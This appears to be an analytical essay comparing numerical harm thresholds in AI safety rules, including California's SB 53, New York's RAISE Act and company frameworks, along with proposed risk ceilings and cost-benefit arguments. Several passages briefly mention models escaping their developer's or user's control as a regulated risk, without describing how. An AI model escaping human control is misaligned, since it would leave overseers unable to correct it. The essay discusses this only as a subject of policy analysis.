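California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability, so developers have to decide for themselves what "material" means.

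| Rule | Number of people | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | defines a harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | defines a harm |
| OpenAI's governance framework | more than 50 killed | defines a harm |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | defines a harm |
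| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | thousands killed, as an example | defines a harm |
| EU code of practice | one killed | requires a report within ten days |
| Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | 50 or more killed | limits the probability to 1 in 5,000 a year |

Only the last row, which isn't about AI, limits a probability. An inspector can compare a factory's estimated risk with 1 in 5,000, but can't compare an AI system's estimated risk with California's 50 deaths, because that figure isn't a probability.

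The version of the RAISE Act in the table also barred developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, which limited risk without setting a numerical threshold. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since 2023.

The definitions don't always agree, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, mentioned only harm to "many individuals". An incident that killed 500 people would now meet the definition in OpenAI's governance framework but would not count as "severe harm" in its preparedness framework. In announcing the newer governance framework, OpenAI (2026) explains that it applies parts of the preparedness framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while the preparedness framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions.

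The rules also pair deaths with different amounts of money. California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion works out to $20 million per death, not far above the official $14.1 million value of a statistical life. The preparedness framework pairs thousands of deaths with hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, it works out to $100 million per death.

Most of these rules would not cover the medical-advice system's shared fault, even though it could kill 20,000 people. California's definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. Bad medical advice from a software fault is probably none of these. Anyone who wants to limit that danger would have to rely on the rules for medical devices.

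None of the AI rules requires a developer to say how many people it expects a model to kill. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it expresses these estimates in tiers that describe what a model can do. A reader can't work out expected deaths from a tier. Under the EU code, a developer may give a numerical range or just a word such as "moderate", according to Ziosi and colleagues.

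### A limit on the chance of catastrophe

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a numerical limit on existential risk from AI. In its example, each leading company may create at most a 1% risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what such a limit would require.

The risk allowed under a monthly limit accumulates over time and across companies. A company that stayed at a limit of 1% a month for a year would create about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Five such companies would together create about a 45% chance, if their risks were independent. To keep the yearly total below 1%, a government would have to limit each of the five to about 0.017% a month.

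Gan adds a second promise, that the rule won't let a rival overtake by delaying AI development more than a year. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would have 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research. Reducing the risk to the permitted level would take at least 17 of the 30 months allowed for development if researchers are as productive as the scenario assumes. If they were half as productive, they would need about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

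The limit also reduces the service customers get, because computers used for safety research can't serve them at the same time. Gan designs one version of the limit to work even when research is barely productive. In that version, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is small.

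*CENTRY* (2026) proposes limiting expected harm instead, with a "risk budget" that sets how much each component of an AI system may contribute to that harm. This is closer to counting expected deaths, but the regulator still has to choose the size of the budget.

### Do thresholds ignore benefits?

A regulator can set a threshold that allows more risk for more useful activities. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did this. They took aviation as a model of acceptable safety and calculated its benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships. The method would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than the company earns from it.

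A threshold set this way still applies to a whole class of systems. Suppose two medical-advice systems each cause 300 expected deaths a year, but one prevents 500 and the other prevents 100. Any limit on caused deaths would allow both or neither, although the first reduces expected deaths by 200 a year overall and the second increases them by 200. The regulator should therefore also compare expected deaths with and without each system.

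Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to high-stakes, highly uncertain decisions, partly because many harms have no obvious price. That is a good reason not to trust a single total of costs and benefits. But any limit on risk still implies a trade-off between harms and benefits, just as any spending on safety implies a monetary value for a life.

### Can the cost of compliance kill people?

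Safety rules cost money, and people with less money spend less on things that keep them alive, such as medical care and safer cars. Keeney developed this argument in a 1990 paper on deaths that result from economic costs, and later wrote a broader guide to decisions about deadly risks, *Understanding life-threatening risks* (Keeney, 1995). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that favours less regulation, applied the argument to AI in *Important question*, its response to a White House draft that required federal agencies to assess the AI systems they use.

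The institute's example assumes that every $75 million of lost income leads to one death, so a rule that costs $1 billion would cause about 13 deaths. The rule also saves 50 lives after five years, so it saves about 37 on balance.

The institute then says that the balance reverses after about ten years. It assumes that businesses would have invested $750 million of the money at a return of 7% a year, and that people would have spent the other $250 million. It also assumes that the loss needed to cause one death grows by 2% a year. After t years, the number of deaths is:

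(750 × 1.07^t + 250) / (75 × 1.02^t)

At ten years this comes to about 19 deaths, far fewer than the 50 lives saved. The number of deaths doesn't reach 50 until about year 33. The investments would have to earn about 19% a year for deaths to outnumber lives saved at ten years.

Even with correct arithmetic, letting the cost grow forever leads to implausible conclusions. By the same reasoning, a rule that cost $1,000 and saved 50 lives would kill more people than it saved after a little over 300 years, if businesses would otherwise have invested the money and all its returns. The calculation includes centuries of growth on the lost investment but leaves out everything that the 50 survivors and their descendants would do.

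The simpler comparison with $75 million is reasonable, but it adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a rule's only benefit is saving lives and it costs $50 million per life saved, an agency that values a statistical life at $14.1 million already rejects it, while the institute's test would allow it. The institute is more persuasive about rules whose costs nobody has estimated. It points out that many AI rules have purposes other than saving lives, so there may be no lives saved to weigh against their cost.

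Suppose the fictional country required $150 million of extra testing before it adopted the medical-advice system. The expense would cause two deaths, by the institute's figure. The testing would offset those deaths within a year if it reduced the chance of the shared fault by more than 0.01 percentage points. A delay would matter more than the money, because about 17 more people would die for each month without the system.

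### The precautionary reply

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts don't agree on its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They consider this a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what it requires. They base the duty partly on the right to life.

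The precautionary principle is a good answer to developers who say a risk is too uncertain to regulate. Without it, a company that never studied its model's dangers would face fewer restrictions than one that studied them carefully. The principle helps much less in deciding how strict a rule should be. Druzin and colleagues stress that the risk of extinction is not zero, but the same is true of almost any risk, so a government still needs a rough idea of how likely the harm is and what each precaution would cost.

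Precaution can also cause irreversible deaths, as it would if the fictional country refused the medical-advice system. The principle is stronger when only one of the two mistakes is permanent for society as a whole, as extinction would be, because nobody would be left to change the decision. Neither mistake is permanent in that sense for the medical-advice system. A country that waits a year can still adopt it, and a country that tries it and loses 20,000 people can still abandon it.
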